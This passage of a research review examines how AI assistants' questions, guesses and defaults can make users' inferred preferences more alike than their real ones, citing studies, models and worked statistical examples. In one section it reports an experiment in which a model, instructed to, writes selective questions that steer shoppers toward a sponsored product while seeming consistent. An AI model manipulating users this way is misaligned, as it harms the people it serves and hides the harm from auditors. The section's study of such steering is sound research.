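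In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs were exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended partly on judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to care.

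In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.19 points on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift in mean ratings from this filtering, but its results section describes them as the gap between the two halves. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

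The link between leniency and inconsistency could partly be an artifact of the rating scale, because someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Inattention is another possible explanation, though the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

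The results are about average ratings and majorities, not how much people differ. But they suggest a risk in cleaning the data. If some of the lenient raters meant what they said, a filter intended to remove noise would also remove one side of a real disagreement.

### Changing the answers but not the goal

In most studies, researchers can't tell whether a new question has changed what people want or only how they report it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by telling participants what to want. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game, which took away a point for each move and gave one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short clips of the vehicle's route.

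People with the same goals can compare clips in different ways. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the goal that pick up a coin, for a score of −2, and another shows three moves towards the goal, for a score of −3. Someone who judges by the points scored in each clip, or "partial return", will prefer the first, while someone who judges by how far each clip falls short of the best possible play, or "regret", will prefer the second. An algorithm that assumes the wrong method will infer the person's goals incorrectly.

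The researchers therefore tried to make people use the method that the algorithm assumed. They compared each intervention with a control group:

- Showing the relevant score beside each clip brought people's answers closer to either method, in groups of 39–43 people.
- Teaching people to calculate the score also worked for both methods, with ten people per group. When people then judged clips from a different game, only the training in partial return still had a detectable effect.
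- Changing only the question had a small effect, with nine people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers detectably towards partial return, compared with "Which path do you prefer?". "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect in the direction intended.

In a version of the game with random events, the question about decision-making again had no clear effect in the intended direction. The researchers also tried a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people judge a clip by how much it improved the expected final score. The new question didn't clearly do that, but it detectably moved people towards judging clips by regret.

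An interface can thus change people's stated preferences without changing the goal behind them. The algorithm usually learned the game's real scoring rules better from the altered answers, although training people in partial return made it learn them worse. Getting people to answer in the same way may even make it easier for a system to detect how their goals differ, just as measuring in the same unit makes heights easier to compare. The experiment couldn't test this because everyone had the same goal.

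### AI interviewers and AI-assisted answers

Research on AI interviewers has mostly looked at the quality of people's answers, not how much the answers vary. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people who answered a chatbot were less likely to pick the easiest acceptable option. People also revealed more about themselves to more conversational chatbots, but were slightly more likely to give socially acceptable answers. Thinking more about answers could make them more varied, while social pressure could make them more alike.

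AI interviewers can also steer people back to the listed options. Tirumala and colleagues describe a voice interviewer that developers can instruct to ask again when someone says "liberal" and the choices are "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal". *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) cites research finding that people leave fewer questions unanswered with AI phone interviewers than on web forms, but that the interviewers are more liable to ask leading questions. If people skip questions because they have no opinion, some of the additional answers will be non-attitudes, and a leading question could push all those answers the same way.

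A longer interview doesn't necessarily reveal what makes someone different. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then asked them to resolve 25 dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy after reading the full transcripts, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was 40.7% accurate. Among the 26 people who answered both tailored and fixed follow-up questions, the tailored ones gave no clear advantage.

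An AI auditor examined the wrong predictions and found that in 85% of cases nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did help GPT-5 identify people's personality types, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not how people make decisions. If people resolve dilemmas only when they face them, they may not yet have made a decision when they are interviewed. A system that has to guess will then do best by predicting the majority's answer for everyone, which makes the inferred preferences identical.

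Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed participants from a popular online research platform, and 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The researchers then compared AI-generated answers with human-written answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions.

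This simulation did not compare people who had AI help with people who did not. Someone who edits an AI draft may put back much of what makes their answer distinctive. The effect on a whole survey also depends on how many people use AI. If 34% of answers came from AI, both answers would be from AI in only about 12% of pairs.

### Can anything distort a constructed preference?

In his review, Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the view that people have no preference until they are asked for one. He illustrates this view with a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them". If Slovic is right, one could object that an assistant has no existing preference to distort. The traveller would have had no preference between the hotels until the assistant asked, so her answer would be the only preference there is.

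For a pure non-attitude, this seems correct. But people construct most preferences from things they already care about. The teacher who changed sides on government spending cared about schools in May and probably still did in June. If a question doesn't bring schools to mind, the teacher's answer leaves out something the teacher cares about, even if there was no finished opinion to misreport.

The comparison that defines homogenization is between procedures, so it doesn't require a true preference either. And if people form preferences while answering, a shared procedure can have more influence. Suppose that person $i$'s answer is the sum of a personal part $a_i$ and a push $b_j$ from whoever asks the question. If people talk to many different questioners, whose pushes are unrelated to the people they question, then

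$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\operatorname{Var}(a)+\operatorname{Var}(b)$$

If everyone uses the same assistant, it pushes everyone's answers the same way, and the second term, the questioner variance, disappears. With a personal variance of 9 and a questioner variance of 4, the total falls from 13 to 9, even if the assistant pushes no harder than a human would.

When people have firm views and the questioner only adds noise, it is reasonable to say that the lost variation came from the questioners and was never part of anyone's own preferences. This is less convincing when people work out what they want during the conversation, because what they take from it becomes part of their preferences. People with weak preferences are probably also easier to pull towards a common answer. For example, if people with firm views move a tenth of the way towards an assistant's suggestion and people without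 firm views move eight tenths of the way, the first group keeps 81% of its variance and the second keeps 4%.

Some researchers think assistants should do more to shape preferences. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, point out that someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, can't say what depth they want. Their model of users, CoPref, divides a product's features into three kinds. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as they are asked. They need to see examples before they can do so for others, and they need an explanation first for technical ones.

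The researchers tested this idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, people could state a preference or ask for help. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. But any written preference counted, so the test couldn't distinguish a real preference from a non-attitude.

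Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a benchmark in which AI agents help simulated users find clothes, films or books. The agent can talk to the user for up to five turns, and then recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the right item, and the user's choice depends partly on how much they have learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the user form them. In the harder condition, none of the five models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, exceeded 56% in any category. The tested models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but did not explain technical features without being asked.

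More informative examples helped. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones raised its average success rate from 36% to 46%. *AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark with a shopping task, also includes preferences that users don't start with. Its "triggered" preferences are for niche options that a user would be unlikely to want unprompted.

In CoShop, each simulated user has a target item whose features determine what the user will prefer. A good explanation can reveal that preference but can't change it, so the benchmark can't show whether agents make people want the same things. Real shoppers have no such target. If ten shoppers hear the same explanation of why deep lugs are safer on mud, all ten may decide they want deep lugs, even those who will walk only on gravel.

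## Which questions are asked and how the rest is filled in

An assistant can ask about only a few of the things that matter to a person, so it has to guess the rest. Both the choice of questions and the guesses can make different people look alike, even when everyone answers honestly and nobody's tastes change.

### One answer from two different people

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two shoppers and two pairs of headphones. The headphones have scores out of 10 on three features. Two of these are comfort and battery life, and the other could be sound quality:

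| | Sound | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

The first shopper gives the three features weights of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.22, 0.68 and 0.10. After a small deduction for the higher price, A is worth 0.760 to the first shopper and B 0.525. For the second shopper, A is worth 0.530 and B 0.801.

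The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both shoppers truthfully say comfort. Their stated preferences are now identical, and the system has no other information to tell them apart. In Li's example, a program that updates its estimates by Bayes' rule picks B for both, which suits only the second shopper.

The program's calculation is correct. If every mix of weights was equally likely beforehand, the answer raises the expected weight on comfort from a third to a half, lowers the weight on battery life to a sixth and leaves sound at a third. With those weights, B is worth about 0.71 and A 0.60. The problem is that the question gives no information about which of these two shoppers is answering. They would have given different answers if the assistant had asked about sound and comfort instead.

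A company could ask such a question on purpose, to sell B. Li tested this with 40 simulated cases, in which a language model, GPT-6 Sol, wrote one question for each shopper. Li used three versions of the model's instructions: neutral, mild commercial and targeted. In the neutral version, the model was to ask about a useful trade-off. The mild commercial version added that the platform would benefit if the shopper chose a particular product, but still instructed the model to remain helpful. In the targeted version, the model was to ask about the sponsored product's best feature and leave out the rival product's. The same model then chose a product in a fresh session, without being told which one was sponsored.

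The mild version had no effect. The model still asked about both features that distinguished the products in 39 of 40 cases, and the sponsored product won 40% of the time, as it did with neutral questions. With the targeted version, the sponsored product won 70% of the time. Compared with neutral questions, the targeted ones made 12 shoppers worse off and none better off, and the average value of the chosen product fell by 0.0547.

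The shoppers were programs with fixed weights, and all the product categories used much the same template, so the experiment can't show how often real assistants do this or how much real shoppers lose. It also measured how often the sponsored product won, not how alike the shoppers' choices were. If one company had sponsored the same product throughout and got these rates, the variance of choosing it would have fallen only from 0.24 to 0.21, because the effect is mostly a shift shared by all shoppers.

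The experiment suggests that an audit would miss the problem if it only checked whether recommendations matched what shoppers had said. An AI judge examined 20 of the targeted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's statements, including five that were clearly worse for the shopper than the alternative. In all 20, however, the same judge found that the question had left out an important trade-off.

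### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Adaptive questions should help to tell people apart, but the way a system adapts can also distort what it learns. Market researchers met this problem in conjoint analysis, which uses people's comparisons of whole products to estimate how much weight they give to each feature. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) studies a popular commercial version that asks people how strongly they prefer one product to another. For each new question, this version chooses two products that the person seems to value almost equally.

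Errors in earlier answers can make two different products seem equal, so a program that asks about the pair with the smallest estimated gap tends to pick pairs whose gap it has underestimated. When the next answer shows a larger gap than estimated, the correction tends to raise the estimated feature weights, with small weights rising proportionally more. Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 identical shoppers whose true weights for ten features of a laptop bag ran from 10 to 100. The program estimated the smallest weight at 11.8 and the largest at 111.6, which made each shopper's priorities look slightly more even than they were.

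A different bias appears when people disagree and a researcher pools their answers. Suppose one traveller gives a pool a weight of 2 and a sea view a weight of 8, and another does the reverse. After a first question comparing the two features, the program asks each traveller directly about the one that seems to matter less to them. The first traveller answers 2 for the pool, and the second answers 2 for the view. Averaging these direct answers gives 2 for both features, although the true average is 5. In a simulation with shoppers whose weights varied, pooled estimates were 41% too low. The bias grows with disagreement, so a feature that divides people can look less important than one they agree about.

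One remedy for these biases is to use another adaptive method, which chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Hauser and Toubia report a bias of at most 1% with this method. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, a reply to their paper, shows that the bias can be ignored in an analysis that follows the likelihood principle, as Bayesian analysis does. Under this principle, all the information in the data about the weights is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers under each possible set of weights. The analysis has to include the earlier answers that were used to choose later questions. It is unclear how this remedy would apply to a language model that makes up its questions and interprets the answers without an explicit model of the person.

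### Why the best guesses vary less than people do

Even perfectly chosen questions leave something to guess. Let $X$ be what a person wants and $h$ the person's answers. To make the average squared error as small as possible, a system should guess $\mathbb{E}[X\mid h]$, the average wish of everyone who would give those answers. Each person's wish is then this guess plus a remainder. Among people who gave the same answers, the remainders average zero, so across the population they are uncorrelated with the guesses and the two variances add up:

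$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid h]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(X\mid h)\big]$$

This is the law of total variance. The first term on the right is the variance of the best guesses, and the second is the average variance in wishes among people who gave the same answers. The second term can't be negative, so the best guesses can't vary more than the wishes, and they vary less unless the answers reveal everyone's wishes exactly. The variance ratio of inferred to held preferences is the share of the variation in wishes that the answers explain.

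The five holidaymakers from earlier want 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 hours of planned activity a day. The assistant asks each of them whether they want more than six hours. Three say no, so it guesses their average of 2.33 hours for each of them, and it guesses 9 hours for each of the other two. The guesses have a variance of 10.67, compared with 13.6 for the hours they actually want. The difference of 2.93 is the variance within the two groups, which is also the average squared error of the guesses. Without the question, the best guess would be 5 hours for everyone, so the guesses would have no variance and an average squared error of 13.6.

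The system could restore the variety by guessing at random, picking 0, 2 or 5 hours with equal probability for anyone who said no. In a large population with this mix of wishes, the guesses would then be as spread out as the wishes, but the average squared error would double to 5.87. Each person is better off on average with the cautious guess. Its drawback appears only across the population, where nobody gets a day with nothing planned although a fifth of people want one.

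Noisy answers have the same effect as incomplete ones. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, explains the standard method for estimating many similar quantities at once, such as the effectiveness of each school in a city. If the true values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each measurement $\hat\theta$ has an error variance of $s^2$, the best estimate for normally distributed values is

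$$\theta^*=w\,\hat\theta+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every measurement towards the mean. Suppose travellers want to walk 8 km a day on average, with a variance of 9, and their answers to an assistant have an error variance of 3. Then $w$ is 0.75, and an assistant could estimate their wishes in several ways:

| Estimate | Variance across travellers | Average squared error |
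|---|---|---|
| 8 km for everyone | 0 | 9 |
| Each traveller's answer as given | 12 | 3 |
| Best estimate | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| Best estimate, stretched to a variance of 9 | 9 | 2.41 |

The raw answers vary more than the travellers' wishes, and the best estimates vary less. An auditor would find that the estimates have 0.56 times the variance of the raw answers, but 0.75 times the variance of the wishes if those could be measured.

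Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for some people. For a traveller who wants to walk only 2 km, the best estimate averages 3.5 km, and its average squared error is 3.9, compared with 3 for the raw answer. Walters's formulas imply that shrinkage increases the error for anyone whose wish is more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2+s^2}$ from the mean. Here that distance is 4.6 km, so if wishes are normally distributed, shrinkage increases the error for the roughly 13% of travellers with the most unusual wishes.

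Shrinkage can reduce total error even when nobody knows how the true values are distributed. Walters cites a theorem by James and Stein that, for three or more equally noisy measurements, a version of shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. But he stresses that this argument is for people who care about the total. Someone who cares about one particular case, or about the worst case, could reasonably prefer the raw measurement. A developer who minimizes average error has chosen to prioritize the total on behalf of every user.

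The last row of the table shows a compromise. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes "constrained Bayes" estimates, which stretch the best estimates away from the mean until their variance matches that of the true values. In the walking example, this restores the full spread and raises the average squared error only from 2.25 to 2.41. It works well here because the answers are informative. When answers explain less than a quarter of the variance, stretched estimates are less accurate than giving everyone the mean, and most of the people they place at the extremes don't belong there.

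### When a language model does the guessing

A language model may fill in a person's preferences without calculating a best estimate. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, finances and other matters. They then had it answer new questions as that participant would, and compared its answers with the participant's own. Answers from these "digital twins" varied less than the participants' answers on 154 of 164 measures, and the correlation between the two averaged only about 0.20.

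The twins' answers were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to their owners' answers. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible answers, the average distance was 0.175 from the model's answers and 0.252 from the owners'. The twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views than for those with strong ones, as one would expect if the model pulls everyone towards a common answer. They were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

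*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed these data along with three other datasets, splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In three of the datasets, the standard deviation of the model's answers was typically 49–63% of the human one (24–40% of the variance). In the fourth, which had four questions from a 2016 election survey, the two standard deviations were almost equal. In all four datasets, predicting that everyone would give the average answer was more accurate for individuals than using the language model's predictions.

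Too little variety can't be the whole explanation, because giving everyone the average answer would produce no variety. By the law of total variance, the standard deviation of the best estimates, divided by that of people's actual answers, equals the correlation between the two. Peng and colleagues' twins had a correlation of about 0.2, which would justify about a fifth of the human spread, but they had 63% of it. The twins therefore varied more than their accuracy justified, though still too little to represent the population.

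At least some of the missing variation reflects people's real opinions. People in one dataset answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable. Most of that stable variance was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of these stable, question-specific differences, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. A long profile may therefore not replace a direct question, although it's unclear from this comparison whether the profile lacked the information or the model failed to use it.

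Training a model on people's answers can make its predictions more varied without making them more accurate, so checking only the spread can mislead developers. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on earlier answers from the same group of people, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of variance it explained through question-specific differences fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

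### When asking costs more than it gains

Asking more questions would improve the guesses, but people don't want to answer questions all day. They also decide how much to tell an assistant in the first place. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, built a mathematical model of when a system should ask. Each user has a yes-or-no preference about each of $n$ features of the output, such as whether an itinerary should include a certain museum. There are two types of user. One type starts by wanting every feature and the other by wanting none, and each preference then flips with probability $p$. The system knows how common the types are but not which type a user is. It asks about $k$ features, guesses the rest and makes $B$ mistakes, which gives the user a utility of

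$$U=n-k-B$$

Answering a question burdens the user as much as a correct guess benefits them. Asking about a feature ensures that the system gets it right, but the burden cancels out that benefit. A question is therefore worth asking only if the answer also improves the system's guesses about other features.

Suppose there are three features, 90% of users belong to the majority type, and each preference has a 10% chance of flipping. If the system asks nothing, it should give everyone what the majority type wants. This matches a user's preference on any one feature with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected number of mistakes is 3 × 0.18 = 0.54, so the expected utility is 2.46. After one question, utility can't exceed 2 even if every remaining guess is right, so asking nothing is best.

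Asking one question wouldn't improve the guesses, and expected utility would fall to 1.64. If the user gives the majority's usual answer, the system makes the same guesses as before. If the user gives the other answer, they are equally likely to be a minority user or a majority user with one unusual preference, so the system can do no better than chance on the other features.

Everyone therefore gets the same output. On average, it is wrong on 0.3 of the three features for majority users and 2.7 for minority users. The average utility is 2.46, with 2.7 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority. Asking questions can't raise this average, even though the system's model of users includes the minority.

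This result depends on the cost of a question, and on the rule that the system decides in advance how many to ask. Suppose a question costs only a quarter as much, and the system asks a second one only when the first answer is unusual. It can then guess that the third preference matches the second answer. Average utility barely rises, from 2.46 to 2.49, but the effect on the two types is very different:

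| | Majority user | Minority user |
|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes with no questions | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Average mistakes with a question and possible follow-up | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Average number of questions | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Change in utility | −0.17 | +1.88 |

The output can also exaggerate the difference between two groups of users. Suppose the two types are equally common and the penalty for asking a question is at its original value. The best policy for three features is then to ask one question and assume that the other two preferences match the answer. Users get either all three features or none, although their real preferences can take eight forms, so many individual differences disappear. Yet the variance in the number of features rises from 1.71 in the preferences to 2.25 in the outputs, because the system treats everyone as a pure example of a type. The outputs are more alike than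 the preferences within each group, but further apart between the two groups.

Park and colleagues also considered systems that care about inequality as well as the average. They measure welfare as the average of $U^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where a higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the users who fare worst. One might expect a more egalitarian system to produce more varied outputs, but this holds only up to a point. They worked out a case with 25 features, equally common types and a 10% chance of each preference flipping:

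| Aversion to inequality ($\gamma$) | Best number of questions | Entropy of outputs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.50 |

With no aversion to inequality, the system infers a user's most likely type and serves that type. As aversion grows, it hedges by mixing features that suit each type, and it adjusts the mix to the user's answers. More questions then lead to more distinct outputs. With extreme aversion, it mainly avoids leaving anyone with zero utility, which happens when every guess is wrong. This is less likely when there are more features to guess, so the system asks fewer questions and there is less reason to treat people differently.

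For a test on real preferences, Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and set the penalty for each question at 0.3. Four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number of questions rose to nine at $\gamma$ = 5 and to all ten at $\gamma$ = 10.

However, the scoring oddly ranks identical, useless guesses above complete knowledge. A system that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" for every sushi would make exactly two mistakes per person, for a utility of 8, while answering all ten questions leaves everyone with 7. Because everyone has the same utility in each case, the ranking holds at any level of aversion to inequality. The best number of questions must therefore depend on how the system guesses as well as on how much weight it gives to inequality. Nobody in the test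 answered a question, so the 0.3 deducted per question is also an assumption.

The model also assumes that the system knows how preferences are distributed and that questions bother everyone equally. But *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that whether a request needs clarifying depends on the user, since some may find it ambiguous and others clear. It describes clarifying questions as still rare in practice, though Park and colleagues note that many leading chatbots now ask them.

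### Agents that choose without asking

When an agent makes the whole choice, it guesses everything it hasn't learned about the person. *The Basic B*** Effect* tested this with the Facebook pages of 1,000 American users. GPT-4o, which is now outdated, chose between two pages up to 50 times for each user. A generic version was given no information about the user, while a personalized version was given the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a summary of the user's posts. The pages chosen were more popular than the baseline's by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic version and 0.08 for the personalized one.

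The baseline weakens this result. The user already followed both pages in every pair, and the researchers picked one at random to represent the user's preference instead of asking which page the user would choose. If people also tend to choose the more popular of two things they like, their actual choices would look less distinctive than random picks too.

A second experiment shows that the choice of baseline matters. The researchers had 348 people choose 10–15 films, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and had agents based on GPT-5-mini choose the same number for them. People's own choices were 0.98 standard deviations less distinctive than random ones, so a random baseline would have made ordinary human choice look like homogenization. Compared with people's real choices, the generic agent's were still 2.20 standard deviations less distinctive, but the personalized agent's were 0.74 standard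 deviations *more* distinctive, which reverses the earlier finding for personalized agents.

Both experiments define a distinctive choice as an unpopular one, not as one that differs from other people's choices. If an agent recommended the same obscure podcast to everyone, each listener would score as distinctive. The generic agent is close to a system that asks nothing, because it received the same list and no information about anyone. Its selections could differ between people only because of chance and the number of items it had to choose.

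The personalized agent's unusual choices weren't necessarily the ones its owner would have made. When it worked from a summary of someone's ChatGPT history, people with rarer tastes were generally no more likely to get rarer selections. The match was much better when the agent saw what the person had already chosen from the same list and picked all the additional items at once. Those selections were slightly more popular than people's own, by 0.20 standard deviations, although the agent couldn't pick anything the person had already taken.

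## Defaults and suggested answers

When a system shows people its guess about what they want, the guess becomes a default. They can change it, so nobody has to accept a travel plan made for the average traveller. But many people leave defaults alone, so those who start from the same default may make choices that are more alike than their preferences.

### Why people keep defaults

Psychologists give three main explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And it can act as a reference point, so that people judge each alternative by what they would give up. For example, a traveller who would never have asked for a morning in Belém may hesitate to delete one that is already in the plan.

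*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out version of a choice, in which people got something unless they declined it, with an opt-in version, in which they had to ask for it. For yes-or-no choices, the opt-out version raised the share who ended up with the option by 27 percentage points on average. This is the difference between two opposite defaults, so the difference between a default and no default is presumably smaller.

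The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 of the 58 results and unclear in ten, and in the other two the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults had more influence on purchases and apparently less on environmental choices. Two coders also rated how strongly each study's design made the default look like a recommendation, made it look like the status quo, or made opting out take effort. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, though few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Even with all these factors taken into account, about 92% of the remaining variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average effect is a poor predictor of how well any particular default will work.

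In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White and colleagues report that defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly, and little or no influence on people who had more time. People often use an assistant to save time, which is when they would be most likely to keep its defaults.

A shared default doesn't always make choices more alike. If it raises the share who choose an option from 50% to 77%, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.18. If it raises the share from 20% to 47%, the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The same holds for quantities. Suppose that a share $k$ of people keep a default $t$ whatever they want, and the others choose for themselves. If wishes have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the choices have a variance of

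$$(1-k)\,\sigma^2+k(1-k)(\mu-t)^2$$

The holidaymakers from earlier wanted an average of 5 hours of planned activity a day, with a variance of 13.6. In a large group with the same mix of wishes, if 40% keep a default of 5 hours, the variance falls to 8.2. If 40% keep a default of 10 hours, it rises to 14.2, because the default creates a cluster far from the average. The default's value affects the spread here because only some people move to it.

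People can also keep a default without coming to prefer it, and the three explanations differ on whether their preferences change. Someone who keeps a default pension plan because switching takes effort still wants what they wanted before, and only the plan they end up with has changed. Someone who takes the default for expert advice may now believe it is better. A reference point changes how people value the alternatives, perhaps only for as long as they think of the default as theirs. Researchers can't tell these apart from figures on who stayed in a pension plan, so they have to remove the default and ask people again what they prefer.

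### Who accepts the AI's default

People may also keep a default after weighing up the alternatives. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, built a mathematical model in which users act rationally and the AI makes the best use of what they tell it, yet outputs still become more alike than preferences. It has four steps:

1. Each user has a type $\theta$, such as the number of hours of planned activity they want. Types follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The AI has this distribution but not the user's type.
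2. The user decides how much effort to put into explaining. The AI receives a signal $s$, which is $\theta$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_U^2$. More effort means less noise.
3. The AI combines the signal with the population distribution by Bayes' rule and produces the output with the smallest expected squared error.
4. A user who expects this to be too much trouble can do the task alone, which gives exactly the right result at a fixed cost $\Gamma$.

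The AI's output $\hat\theta$ in the third step is the shrinkage estimate from the previous section, a weighted average of the signal and the mean, except that users now choose how noisy their own answers are. A user who explains nothing gets $\mu$, the default. One who works with the AI picks the noise level that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_U^2}\right)$$

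The first term is the error in the output. The second is the amount of information in the signal multiplied by $\lambda$, the effort of communicating each unit of information. An exact signal would contain infinite information, so nobody sends one.

Suppose travellers want 5 hours of planned activity on average, with a standard deviation of 1 hour. If $\lambda$ is 1 and planning alone costs 1.2, the formulas give these results:

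| Hours wanted | What the user does | Average hours in the plan | Squared error | Cost of explaining or planning | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Keeps the default | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5 | Keeps the default | 5.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5.8 | Keeps the default | 5.0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 6.0 | Explains | 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 7.0 | Explains more | 6.6 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
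| 8.0 | Plans alone | 8.0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Users with common tastes accept the default because it is already close to what they want, and explaining their preferences would take more effort than the improvement is worth. In this example, the 61% of travellers whose preferences fall within about 52 minutes of the average accept it. Those just inside that limit get the plans furthest from what they want, because their tastes are not quite unusual enough to make explaining worthwhile. People with rarer tastes are worse off overall, but the effort they put into explaining gets them plans closer to their wishes.

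The variance of the plans is a little over half that of the wishes. Most travellers get the same plan, and the AI pulls the plans of those who explain their wishes towards the average. Only the 1.4% who plan without the AI avoid this. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs always vary less than preferences, and that the gap widens as communicating with the AI takes more effort. If people can opt out, some of the variety returns when communicating takes a lot of effort, because the users with the most unusual preferences stop using the AI.

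The model can also produce a common shift. Suppose the AI's default is 5.2 hours instead of 5. Travellers who want more than 5.1 hours are slightly better off and the others slightly worse off, so average satisfaction hardly changes. But everyone who keeps the default gets 12 more minutes of planned activity. A company that tracked only user satisfaction would probably miss the shift.

### When the outputs train the next AI

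Castro and colleagues then repeat the process. Users' tastes stay the same, but in each new round the AI treats the previous round's outputs as the population's preferences, much as recommender systems retrain on clicks they have influenced. After the first round, three in five travellers in the training data appear to want exactly 5 hours.

The less an AI expects preferences to vary across the population, the less weight it gives to what each user says. If it assumes that preferences are normally distributed with variance 1, and the user's signal has noise of variance 1, the signal moves the output halfway from the default to what the user said. If the variance it assumes has fallen to 0.1, the same signal moves the output only 9% of the way. Users then have to explain more to get the same result, and some give up, which narrows the next round's data further.

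If everyone has to use the AI and the cost of communication stays the same, the outcome depends on how extreme people's preferences can be. The following results apply to symmetric distributions in which no single preference has a lump of people holding it:

- If preferences have a limit, outputs collapse to a single point after a finite number of rounds, however cheap communication is.
- If preferences have no limit but a finite variance, outputs never collapse completely in a finite number of rounds, though their variance may shrink towards zero. Castro and colleagues believe that this happens with a normal distribution, but they haven't proved it.
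- If extreme preferences are so common that the variance is infinite, the variance of the outputs stays infinite too.

The limit matters because it caps what anyone can gain by explaining their preferences. Accepting the default gives a user at distance $B$ from the average an error of $B^2$, so explaining can't reduce their error by more than that. As the range of preferences the AI expects narrows, giving a signal precise enough to change the output eventually takes more effort than this reduction is worth. Without a limit, some users would always be far enough from the default for explaining to be worthwhile. A day has only 24 hours, so if the model's other assumptions hold, people's plans for daily activity would collapse to the default.

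People could gather around a few options before gathering around one, so outputs don't necessarily move steadily towards the average. In simulations, the first round left a large cluster of outputs at the default and a smaller cluster on either side, from users who had explained their preferences. These smaller clusters then attracted other users' outputs.

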